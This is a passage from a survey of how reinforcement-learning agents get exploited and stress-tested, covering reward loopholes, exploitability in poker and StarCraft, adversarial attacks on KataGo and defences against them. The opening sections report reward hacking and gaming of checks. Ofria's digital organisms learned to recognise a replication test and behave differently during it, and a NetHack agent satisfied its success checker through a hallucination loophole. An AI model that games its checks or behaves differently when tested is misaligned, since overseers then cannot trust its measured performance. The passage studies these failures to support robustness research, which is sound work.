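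Although the collections give no rates, operators can use them as a list of things to try. To test the reward, an operator can look for any source of points that renews itself and work out what an agent would earn by staying near it. A crude script that steered the CoastRunners boat round the lagoon would have revealed the problem before any training. To test the environment, the operator can write deliberately absurd scripts that run for the boundary, push every object into every corner, grab whatever the agent is standing on, or send the largest number the software accepts. Lehman and colleagues describe two precedents for sending very large numbers. In a 1997 student tournament of noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board, one evolved program won many games by playing a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier,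 evolution found a braking force so large that it overflowed to zero in the computer's arithmetic and earned a perfect score for gentleness.

It also helps to decide in advance what result would be too good to believe. The researcher had expected the braking problem to take many generations, so he became suspicious of the simulator when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately.

If an item on the list would be very harmful, the operator may be able to limit the agent's actions instead of relying on a prediction. After the physicists complained about the strain on their reactor, the researchers removed the auxiliary coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, so no policy it learned could misuse them. This works only for actions that somebody thinks to remove, and in this case the researchers did so after the controller had used the coils on the real machine.

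Patching one exploit may lead to another. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When he made the test inputs match normal conditions, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the running population instead of using a separate test. Many patches do hold, and Sims's creatures learned to move properly once he corrected the physics, but a successful patch is little evidence of how many other exploits remain.

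A list of past exploits includes only the loopholes that past agents were able to find. One task in the game NetHack is to reach a character called the Oracle, who is several levels down in the dungeon, and earlier methods often failed at it. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with extra rewards for what a language model rated as progress, and it succeeded 40% of the time. They found that it never left the first level. Instead, it killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every monster change its appearance at random. It then waited until a monster looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle. The earlier agents could have used the same loophole, but they were not good enough at exploring to find it.

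## Poker and StarCraft: measuring how badly a self-trained agent can be beaten

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins whatever the other loses, an operator can in principle measure a policy's worst case without relying on a list of past exploits. This measure, called exploitability, is how badly any possible opponent could beat the policy, including opponents nobody has thought of yet. A computer can calculate it exactly for a small game, but nobody can compute it for a large game such as StarCraft, even though it is defined there too.

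### The best possible opponent

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definitions. Let $v_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the first player's expected winnings when policy $\pi_1$ meets policy $\pi_2$. A best response to $\pi_1$ is an opposing policy that makes those winnings as small as possible:

$$b(\pi_1) = \arg\min_{\pi_2} v_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

If both sides play perfectly, the first player expects to win a fixed amount $v_1^*$, the value of the game. Against its best response, a policy falls short of that value by

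$$\delta_1(\pi_1) = v_1^* - v_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)).$$

Exploitability is the average of this shortfall over the two seats, $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1 point and a loss −1. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock would gain nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25, so paper is the best response. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0 and the policy's exploitability is 0.25. A policy that plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because every opponent breaks even against it on average.

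Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone, which is exactly when exploitability is zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy wins at least the value of the game, on average, against every possible opponent. If self-play reached an equilibrium, the operator would therefore have a bound on the agent's losses without having to foresee opponents' strategies. The bound applies to average winnings, so a poker agent with an equilibrium policy can still lose a hand to bad cards. Nor does it guarantee large wins against weak players. For example, playing rock, paper and scissors equally often only draws, on average, with someone who always plays rock.

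### Why self-play may not reach an equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that favours rock breaks even against a copy of itself, as does the perfect policy, so the two cannot be distinguished by their self-play results.

Further training does not necessarily make an agent harder to beat. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how a rock-paper-scissors agent that prefers rock may switch to paper, which beats its current self, then to scissors, and eventually back to rock. Each version is easy to beat, but averaged over a full cycle, the versions play each option a third of the time, which is the equilibrium.

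Fictitious self-play uses this averaging by training the agent against an even mixture of all its past policies. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the mixture converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. This guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the newest policy, which is usually the one people deploy. Cycling is a problem well beyond toy games. *ApproxED* (2023), which proposes training directly against learned best responses, reports that earlier methods for games with continuous choices usually cycle or diverge.

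Another measure is how often trained agents form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, trained agents by self-play on Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Of the trios drawn from the 20 strongest agents, 15% formed a cycle. The agents' rankings against each other were also a poor predictor of their results against other opponents. The three that did best against two language models finished 16th, 17th and 20th when the top 20 played each other. This may be because their training reserved at least 40% of games for fixed opponents instead of recent copies of themselves. That explanation is tentative because the study used only one random seed, but the mismatch between the rankings is clear.

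Tesauro's warning that self-play may explore only a narrow part of a game applies to StarCraft too. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them clumsily at first and wins less often, so training steers it back to ground units. Neither the agent nor the copy it plays against then gets any practice at using aircraft or defending against them.

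### Exact measurements in small games

Leduc poker is a simplified poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, small enough for a computer to find an exact best response in about 30 microseconds. Timbers and colleagues used it to examine a network trained for 100,000 episodes with a standard RL method. The network's exploitability was 2.39 chips a game, slightly worse than the 2.37 of a player who acts at random.

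The network also played against a nearly perfect equilibrium policy, which won only 0.72 chips a game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. An operator who tested the network only against such an opponent would have missed more than two-thirds of its weakness. Equilibrium play is designed to guard against losses rather than to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, tested what happens when important situations are hard to reach. They modified two small games: Kuhn poker, which is even simpler than Leduc, and a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. To make a move, an agent had to walk across a grid to the square representing that move. It had only enough steps for the shortest route, so one wrong step meant forfeiting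 the game, which was penalised more heavily than any ordinary defeat. Because the players could not see or disturb each other while walking, the researchers could calculate how often a policy would end up on each square, convert it into a policy for the original game, and compute its exploitability exactly.

Without the walking, ordinary self-play reached low exploitability in both games. With walks of 10 steps, it stalled in Goofspiel at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, and with 20 steps it stayed at about 6, which the researchers describe as no meaningful learning. The walking did not change the game's strategy, but the agents never reached some of the squares. These results came from the best of many training settings, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation.

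Exploitability fell substantially when the researchers started some or all training games from positions in 1,000 recorded games. The recorded player knew the routes but chose its bids and bets at random, so the recordings gave the agent access to situations rather than examples of good strategy. This method can also mislead the agent. In a third game, which the researchers designed to expose this problem, starting every episode from a recorded position gave the agent false beliefs about what its opponent had probably done, and exploitability settled above 0.7 even without any walking. Mixing in ordinary starts and telling the agent which kind of start it had largely fixed this.

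In these games an operator could detect the problem by watching for forfeits. Forfeits would not reveal that a StarCraft agent never tries aircraft, because this does not hurt its results until it faces an opponent that uses aircraft.

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied a different worst case, in which an attacker changes the game. The attacker chooses when to remove one of the victim's legal actions, such as raising, before the victim acts. Hardware faults or withdrawn software functions could similarly restrict a real agent's actions. Kujur trained a network to choose the removals and compared it with random removal in Leduc poker, using decks with 3, 5, 10 and 20 card ranks. The victim kept training while the attacker interfered.

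| States in which the victim may have to act | Reward per hand, no removal | Random removal | Learned removal | Learned ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

Kujur presents this as an advantage that grows with the complexity of the game. But nearly all the growth occurs between the first two rows, mostly because random removal became less harmful. Subtracting what the victim lost anyway gives ratios of 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, in row order. It is safer to conclude that testing with random faults badly underestimates what a deliberate attacker can do, and did so more in the three larger games than in the smallest. Reaching an equilibrium would not have protected the victim here, because an equilibrium applies only to one set of rules.

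### Training an opponent when the game is too large

Computing an exact best response requires going through the whole tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues put this at the edge of what is feasible for two-player limit Texas hold 'em, which has around $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold 'em, which has about $10^{160}$ decision points, and Go are far too large.

The researchers instead trained an opponent to beat the agent. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is part of the environment, so beating it becomes an ordinary RL problem for a single learner. They combined learning with a search like AlphaGo's and gave the search access to the fixed policy. In poker, the learner could use that policy to work out how likely each hidden hand was, given the bets so far, but could not see the hidden cards. They call the result an approximate best response.

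Whatever opponent $\hat{b}$ comes out of this training, it cannot do better than the true best response, so

$$v_1^* - v_1(\pi_1, \hat{b}) \le \delta_1(\pi_1).$$

As with any search for bad behaviour, the result is only a lower bound on the worst case, and in a large game nobody knows how much worse the true figure is.

Tests on very simple poker players, whose true exploitability is easy to calculate by hand, show that a method can miss about a third of it. Timbers and colleagues compared their learned opponent with local best response, an older method that looks a short way ahead using a rule of thumb specific to poker. Against a player who acts at random, the learned opponent found 98.9% of the true exploitability and the older method found 64.6%. Against a player who always calls, the learned opponent found only 69% and the older method found 99.1%, because its rule of thumb assumes an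 opponent who always calls.

Their chess experiment is an even stronger warning that a failed search for weaknesses does not show an agent is safe. They trained their own version of AlphaZero and set the learner against copies saved at different stages. It beat the copy from 50,000 training updates but found no way to beat copies from 100,000 or later. Those later copies were still far from perfect, since even the fully trained agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above its fifth level. The researchers think the learner failed because it never won a game and so had no rewards to learn from.

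In Go, the learner did find a way to win against an agent that always beat two established Go programs. The learner avoided passing until the board was nearly full. When it passed, the agent rated its own position as winning and passed too, then lost under computer scoring, which counts dead stones that human players would remove. Giving the agent more search time made the exploit slower to find but did not prevent it. One could object that this is a quirk of scoring and not a weakness at Go. The same objection came up again when researchers trained adversaries against KataGo, a much stronger program.

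Exploitability is a crude measure in chess and Go. A strong agent that loses to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, since the right opponent beats either one every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. This seems more useful to an operator, who will often care how much time and computing power an attack takes, although the result still depends on the attacker's method.

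### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In December 2018, an early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa. MaNa beat AlphaStar in another game the next month. According to The Escapist, he had noticed that it tended to move its whole army together instead of splitting it.

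Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers whether such flaws had been there all along. Korzekwa argues that the last agent lost mainly because it had a restricted view of the map and half the training time. The earlier wins cannot settle the question, because the professionals faced a different agent in every game and DeepMind therefore had only one result for each.

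For the version it released in October 2019, DeepMind built the search for weaknesses into training. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents together for 44 days in what they call a league. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races. Another three, the main exploiters, trained against the current main agents to find ways of beating them. The remaining six, the league exploiters, trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could counter. The league also kept almost 900 frozen copies of agents from earlier in training.

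In half its games, a main agent met opponents from this collection with a probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is its win rate against that opponent and $p$ is a positive constant. With $p = 2$, it meets an opponent that it beats half the time 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time, and it never meets one that it always beats. If it instead met 900 opponents equally often, one exploiter that won every game would lower its average win rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point and would have little effect on training. Vinyals and colleagues describe their weighting as a step from maximising the average result towards maximising the worst one.

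AlphaStar's designers also anticipated the problem that spoiled the chess experiment. When an exploiter won fewer than 20% of its games, it practised against past main agents closer to its own level until it won often enough to learn.

In a simplified comparison, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. As training continued, the exploiters did worse against the main agents, and so did a separate set of agents trained to follow 17 particular strategies. Vinyals and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing robustness. They are probably right, but the exploiters' results again give only a lower limit on how badly the main agents can be beaten. The exploiters had limited time, and each new attempt began from a network trained to imitate humans, so they may have missed weaknesses that only strategies far from human play would expose.

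DeepMind then entered AlphaStar in the game's public online matches, where it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It played under anonymous accounts, and the final version played only 30 games with each race, so opponents had little chance to study it or return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions "do not directly measure" how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

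### OpenAI Five's public matches

OpenAI ran the missing test on Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building called the Ancient in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months, playing its current self in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. Five days later, OpenAI let anyone play against it, partly to learn whether creative opponents could beat it consistently.

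Before the matches, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known its earlier one-on-one bot was exploitable but did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. In *OpenAI Finals*, Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a trick that the bot could not handle. The public had found plenty of these against the one-on-one bot, and Irpan thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

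OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) over four days. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins; excluding them raises the loss rate from 0.58% to 1.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games. At that point, the rule of three would have put an upper limit of about 0.65% on the loss rate, slightly above the final 0.58%.

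That figure did not predict the worst case. Of 3,193 teams, 29 won at least once, and one team won ten games in a row. If every team had a 0.58% chance of winning each game, humans would win all ten games in a given run about once in $10^{22}$ attempts, so the team had found a method that worked.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes a strategy that human players used against OpenAI Five. The players avoided large fights and spread out to attack along separate paths. They intercepted creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no creeps are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and strike at buildings, and bought items that damage buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to defend the Ancient once it was exposed.

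Irpan had foreseen this kind of failure, though not these specific tactics, and "cheap trick" understates how much coordination the plan took. The agent's history also contained a hint. Berner and colleagues recall that early versions favoured big group fights and fell behind when opponents avoided them, and that the final version still relied heavily on such fights.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI concluded that nobody had found the easy exploits common in hand-programmed bots, and this made him more confident that future systems could be made robust. His claim about exploits is fair, since 99% of the teams never won. But OpenAI closed the matches after four days, so few other teams had time to learn the winning method. Brockman also acknowledged that the system's hand-written parts, which handled tasks such as the order of purchases, were a weakness that further training would not fix.

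A stronger test came from OpenAI a few weeks later. Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch for two months with the final version of their software, mainly to check how well their training methods worked. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the one that had beaten the world champions, even though the researchers were not looking for exploits.

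## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

OpenAI's retrained Dota 2 agent presumably beat its predecessor by playing the game better. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed that a trained agent can also lose to an opponent that plays very badly. They took simulated humanoid robots that had learned simple sports by self-play, stopped one (the victim) from learning further, and trained another (the adversary) only to beat it.

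In one of these sports, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary, which trained for less than 3% as long as the runner, never learned to stand up, but it won 86% of the time while lying on the ground in contorted positions. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner observed rather than by blocking it. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain this, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

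Further training against the adversary protected the runner from it, but the researchers repeated the attack and found a new adversary that won by physical interference. These robots were much clumsier than people, so a very strong agent might still not have such weaknesses.

### Training against a frozen victim

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested that hope on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo, which David Wu created in 2019, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The researchers chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. There was also a theoretical argument for optimism, that games like Go contain fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles as the players get stronger.

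KataGo's strength depends on its visits, the number of positions its search examines before each move. The researchers estimated that the network they attacked was already superhuman at about 128 visits. Training it took at least 15,881 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day.

In this attack, the adversary can run the victim's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of KataGo can, but has no access to the network's weights. The adversary starts as a small, randomly initialised network that takes about 1/48 as much compute to run as KataGo's. It plays repeatedly against the frozen victim and learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from the victim's turns, it would learn to imitate KataGo.

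The adversary also needs a different kind of search. A self-play program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent would choose moves as it does, and this assumption is wrong when the opponent is KataGo. So whenever the adversary's search reaches a position $s$ where the victim is to move, it draws the move from the victim's own network:

$$a \sim \pi_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid s).$$

On its own turns, the adversary weighs moves much as AlphaGo did. On KataGo's turns, it predicts KataGo's move without running the search that the real KataGo would run, so the prediction is imperfect, but it was good enough to beat KataGo. A perfect prediction would require running KataGo's whole search on each of those turns, which would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

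A random network would lose every game to KataGo and might learn nothing, which was apparently the problem in Timbers and colleagues' chess experiment. Wang and colleagues therefore started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary was winning most of its games. Once they reached the latest version, they increased its search in steps, up to 131,072 visits. KataGo's training method also has the network predict details such as who will own each point of the board, so the adversary could learn something even from games it lost.

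### An early exploit that a simple rule stopped

The adversary first found the trick that Timbers and colleagues had seen, in which the victim passes too early and loses under computer scoring. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute.

Wang and colleagues replied to the objection that this was only a quirk of scoring. They said that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. The exploit was rather fragile, and stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions a move.

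The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves are inside territory it cannot lose. The adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the rule created a new weakness. In some Go positions, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones. When no useful moves remain elsewhere, KataGo should pass, but the rule forbids it. Another adversary learned to set up these positions and beat the patched program, though it lost to the unpatched version.

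### Capturing a ring

The researchers then repeated the attack on the patched KataGo and found the much more serious cyclic attack. The only rule needed to understand it is that a player captures a connected group of stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point the group touches.

The adversary begins by placing a few stones where KataGo is strong. They look doomed, and KataGo surrounds them with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points that the ring touches. KataGo could save the ring by breaking out or by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until neither is possible. The ring is so large that losing it decides the game.

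In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before the tenth move. The adversary started its small group at move 20 and began the outer encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. In games like this one, KataGo's estimate is usually above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

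The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. A later estimate of that share is 10%, based on a higher figure for KataGo's training compute.

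This adversary is a poor Go player. It earned a beginner's rating in more than 2,300 games on a public server. A novice on the research team also beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats every professional.

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never played before. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so the predictions were often wrong. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

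People can use the method without a computer. After studying the adversary's games, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a Go server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. He won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would almost certainly let a professional beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Keeping a program's network secret may therefore give little protection, because an attacker can learn the method from a similar public program.

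More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win when searching with 1,600 visits, and found that with 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries trained against deeper search learned traps that took longer to play out. The average gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4, which put the capture further beyond the reach of its search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

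### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022 by adversarial training, or training an agent on the attacks found against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested his repair and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Go seemed a favourable setting for a defence because an opponent has few legal moves and the attack is simple enough to explain to a beginner.

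They judged robustness partly by the cost of an attack. For a victim with policy $\pi$, let

$$R(\pi) = \text{the least compute that can train an adversary to win half its games against } \pi.$$

The adversary must use no more computing power per move than the victim. $R(\pi)$ cannot be larger than the compute used to train $\pi$, because repeating the same training produces an equal player, which would win half the time. An attack that works with a small fraction of that compute probably exploits a flaw rather than just playing better. Only a successful attack gives a limit on $R(\pi)$, and it is an upper limit.

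| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023, added positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023, added positions | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
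| KataGo December 2023, added positions | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024, more added positions | Larger cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo May 2024, more added positions | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
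| After nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

These shares include the cost of any earlier adversary from which a new one started.

Wu hand-picked positions containing rings, many from the adversary's games, and made KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from them. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 400 games against the updated KataGo playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

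Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received more than twice as much of this training. A new cyclic adversary beat it, and so did an adversary that used no ring. The second adversary's "gift" attack relies on a rule that forbids recreating any earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. As a result, an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks each move the rule forbids.

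In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training data. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers then took the adversary that had won 47% of its games in 2023 and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, using less than 1% of the compute that had gone into training KataGo by then. It learned to make bigger, oblong rings and won most of its games, even at 65,536 visits.

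Tseng and colleagues then automated the contest over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and through self-play in the rest, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversary took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The final KataGo was slightly weaker at ordinary Go but still superhuman.

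The ninth adversary, which the final KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained new adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions. One of these leaves many of its own stones in *atari*, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. KataGo leaves them uncaptured and plays a connecting move that uses up the last safe point of its own ring.

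The atari adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and its training had stalled. The final KataGo was still vulnerable with deep search, as the ninth adversary showed, but an operator who had run only the atari attack might reasonably have concluded that it was nearly safe. Stalled training is hard to interpret, because the original cyclic adversary had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly began to beat KataGo with deep search. Starting from a stronger player did not help either. When the researchers started an adversary as an exact copy of the 2022 KataGo, its win rate in training stayed flat for 50 million steps.

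KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all appear to use convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. It lost 78% to an adversary adapted to beat it, even at 65,536 visits.

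The compute share is high, at 467%, because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the share includes the 2,223 GPU-days spent training the original adversary, from which this one started. Adapting it took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's training. This is weaker evidence than the KataGo results that an exploit can be found with little compute, though the adversary still won by capturing rings.

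### Why rings cause trouble

Wu offered an explanation in early 2023, in the comments on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is safe, a network has to count the empty points it touches. Wu suggested that KataGo does this by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one more empty point beside it, it passes four to the west. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but in a ring a total can circle the group and add the same points again. A ring with five empty points might therefore appear to have ten or fifteen and look safe.

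A correct method would have to track which points it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Training did little to reinforce such a method, because by Wu's estimate large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. He was more than 70% confident that the limits of convolutional networks and the shortage of examples together explained the problem.

There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement often disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the rest of the fight stayed much the same. Wang and colleagues swapped single stones to make or break a ring and found that a few parts of one network layer reacted strongly. Adversarial training changed the same parts.

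The transformer result is evidence against blaming convolution alone. Wu had said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defences, withdrew an earlier guess that convolutions were to blame. The commenter now suspected that the attacks delay the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to predict. That fits the slower traps that Wang and colleagues measured, but it does not explain why breaking the ring helps so much. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had only 16 layers. They accept that a much deeper one might judge rings correctly, but they doubt that a few more layers would be enough, because theirs misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board.

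Wu's point about scarce examples still holds, but it doesn't fully explain KataGo's weakness. KataGo learned to handle the rings it was shown without learning to handle rings in general, whereas a person who understands one cyclic attack can defend against nearly all of them. In the nine rounds, later versions given at least 16 visits usually beat all the earlier adversaries. KataGo was therefore accumulating defences, contrary to another commenter's prediction on the 2023 essay that it would keep forgetting old ones as it learned new ones. Nobody knows how many defences it would need, but Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be sufficient.

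Tseng and colleagues mainly suspect self-play. If both copies of a program misjudge rings in the same way, neither will try to capture one, so training does not penalise the mistake. This is plausible, and it resembles the case of the StarCraft agent that never learns to use aircraft. But all the Go programs in these experiments learned by self-play, so the results cannot distinguish an effect of self-play from a more general weakness of neural networks, as Tseng and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would be to train a strong Go program against dedicated exploiters, like those in AlphaStar's league, and then attack it in the same way.

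### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still under development. A recent major release added support for transformer networks, which the release notes describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation (*Releases*, 2026). This may make KataGo a better player, but the experiment with the vision transformer gives no reason to expect that it will remove the weakness. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they left out the larger networks that KataGo began to release that month because running them would have required extra engineering work. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a later network.

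*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly. MADRID does not need to train an adversary, so it should use much less compute than an attack that takes thousands of GPU-days. Finding a bad situation is weaker evidence than finding a winning adversary, though, because the agent's play may prevent a real opponent from ever reaching that situation.

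A match in July 2026 gives a sense of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, long the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap, meaning that he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He apparently won by normal play rather than a known exploit. Three games are a small sample, and many people had expected KataGo to be further ahead of humans. Even so, the best human player needed two extra stones to win the match, while Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

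### What people could have known

Before 2022, people could easily foresee that KataGo had weaknesses of some sort. Perfect play is out of reach in Go, and Wu had already patched several blind spots by hand, including the "ladder", a long zigzag chase that beginners learn early. Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, had built a board position that a person could win by following a simple rule. When KataGo played the position against itself, the side that should have won lost 40% of the time. That position helped inspire the project.

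The particular weakness was much harder to foresee. Wang and colleagues did not know that Go programs misjudged rings until their adversary exploited the mistake, and to their knowledge nobody else had exploited it in about three years of heavy public use of KataGo. Crude scripts that might expose a faulty simulator would not have found it. The researchers tried four, including one that played random moves near the edge and one that mirrored the opponent's moves. The best won 45% of its games against KataGo without search when it had the advantage of playing white, but none worked well once KataGo used four visits of search.

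After 2022, people knew what kind of weakness to expect. In Gleave and colleagues' earlier work on robots, a repair had stopped one adversary and a new one had soon replaced it. Anyone who predicted that a new variant of the ring attack would beat each new defence would have been right about the KataGo networks of 2023 and 2024, the version that went through nine rounds, and the transformer. That prediction would not have included the shape of the next ring or how much training it would take to find it.

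There was also no single failure rate to predict. The same 2022 network lost almost no games to ordinary human players but lost 97% of its games to an adversary that a novice could beat, so its record depended almost entirely on whether its opponents knew how to exploit its weakness. An operator who had tested the December 2023 network on every known type of ring would still have missed the gift attack, which exploits a different kind of weakness.

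## Simulated driving and walking: searching for rare failures

KataGo's opponents could steer it back to the same weakness in every game. A self-driving car or a walking robot seldom has such an opponent, so it makes sense to ask how often it will fail in the situations it ordinarily meets. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried to find failures that ordinary tests miss by predicting where an agent would fail. Their paper, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, is the starting point for much of the later work.

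### Two agents that seldom fail

One of DeepMind's agents drove a simulated car. Each episode took place on a different randomly generated track, and the agent failed if the car hit a wall. The other agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet from a randomly chosen standing pose, and it failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 70 centimetres. The researchers took extra care in training to make failures rare. For example, they trained the driving agent on sharper bends than those in the tests, which cut its failure rate roughly 20-fold.

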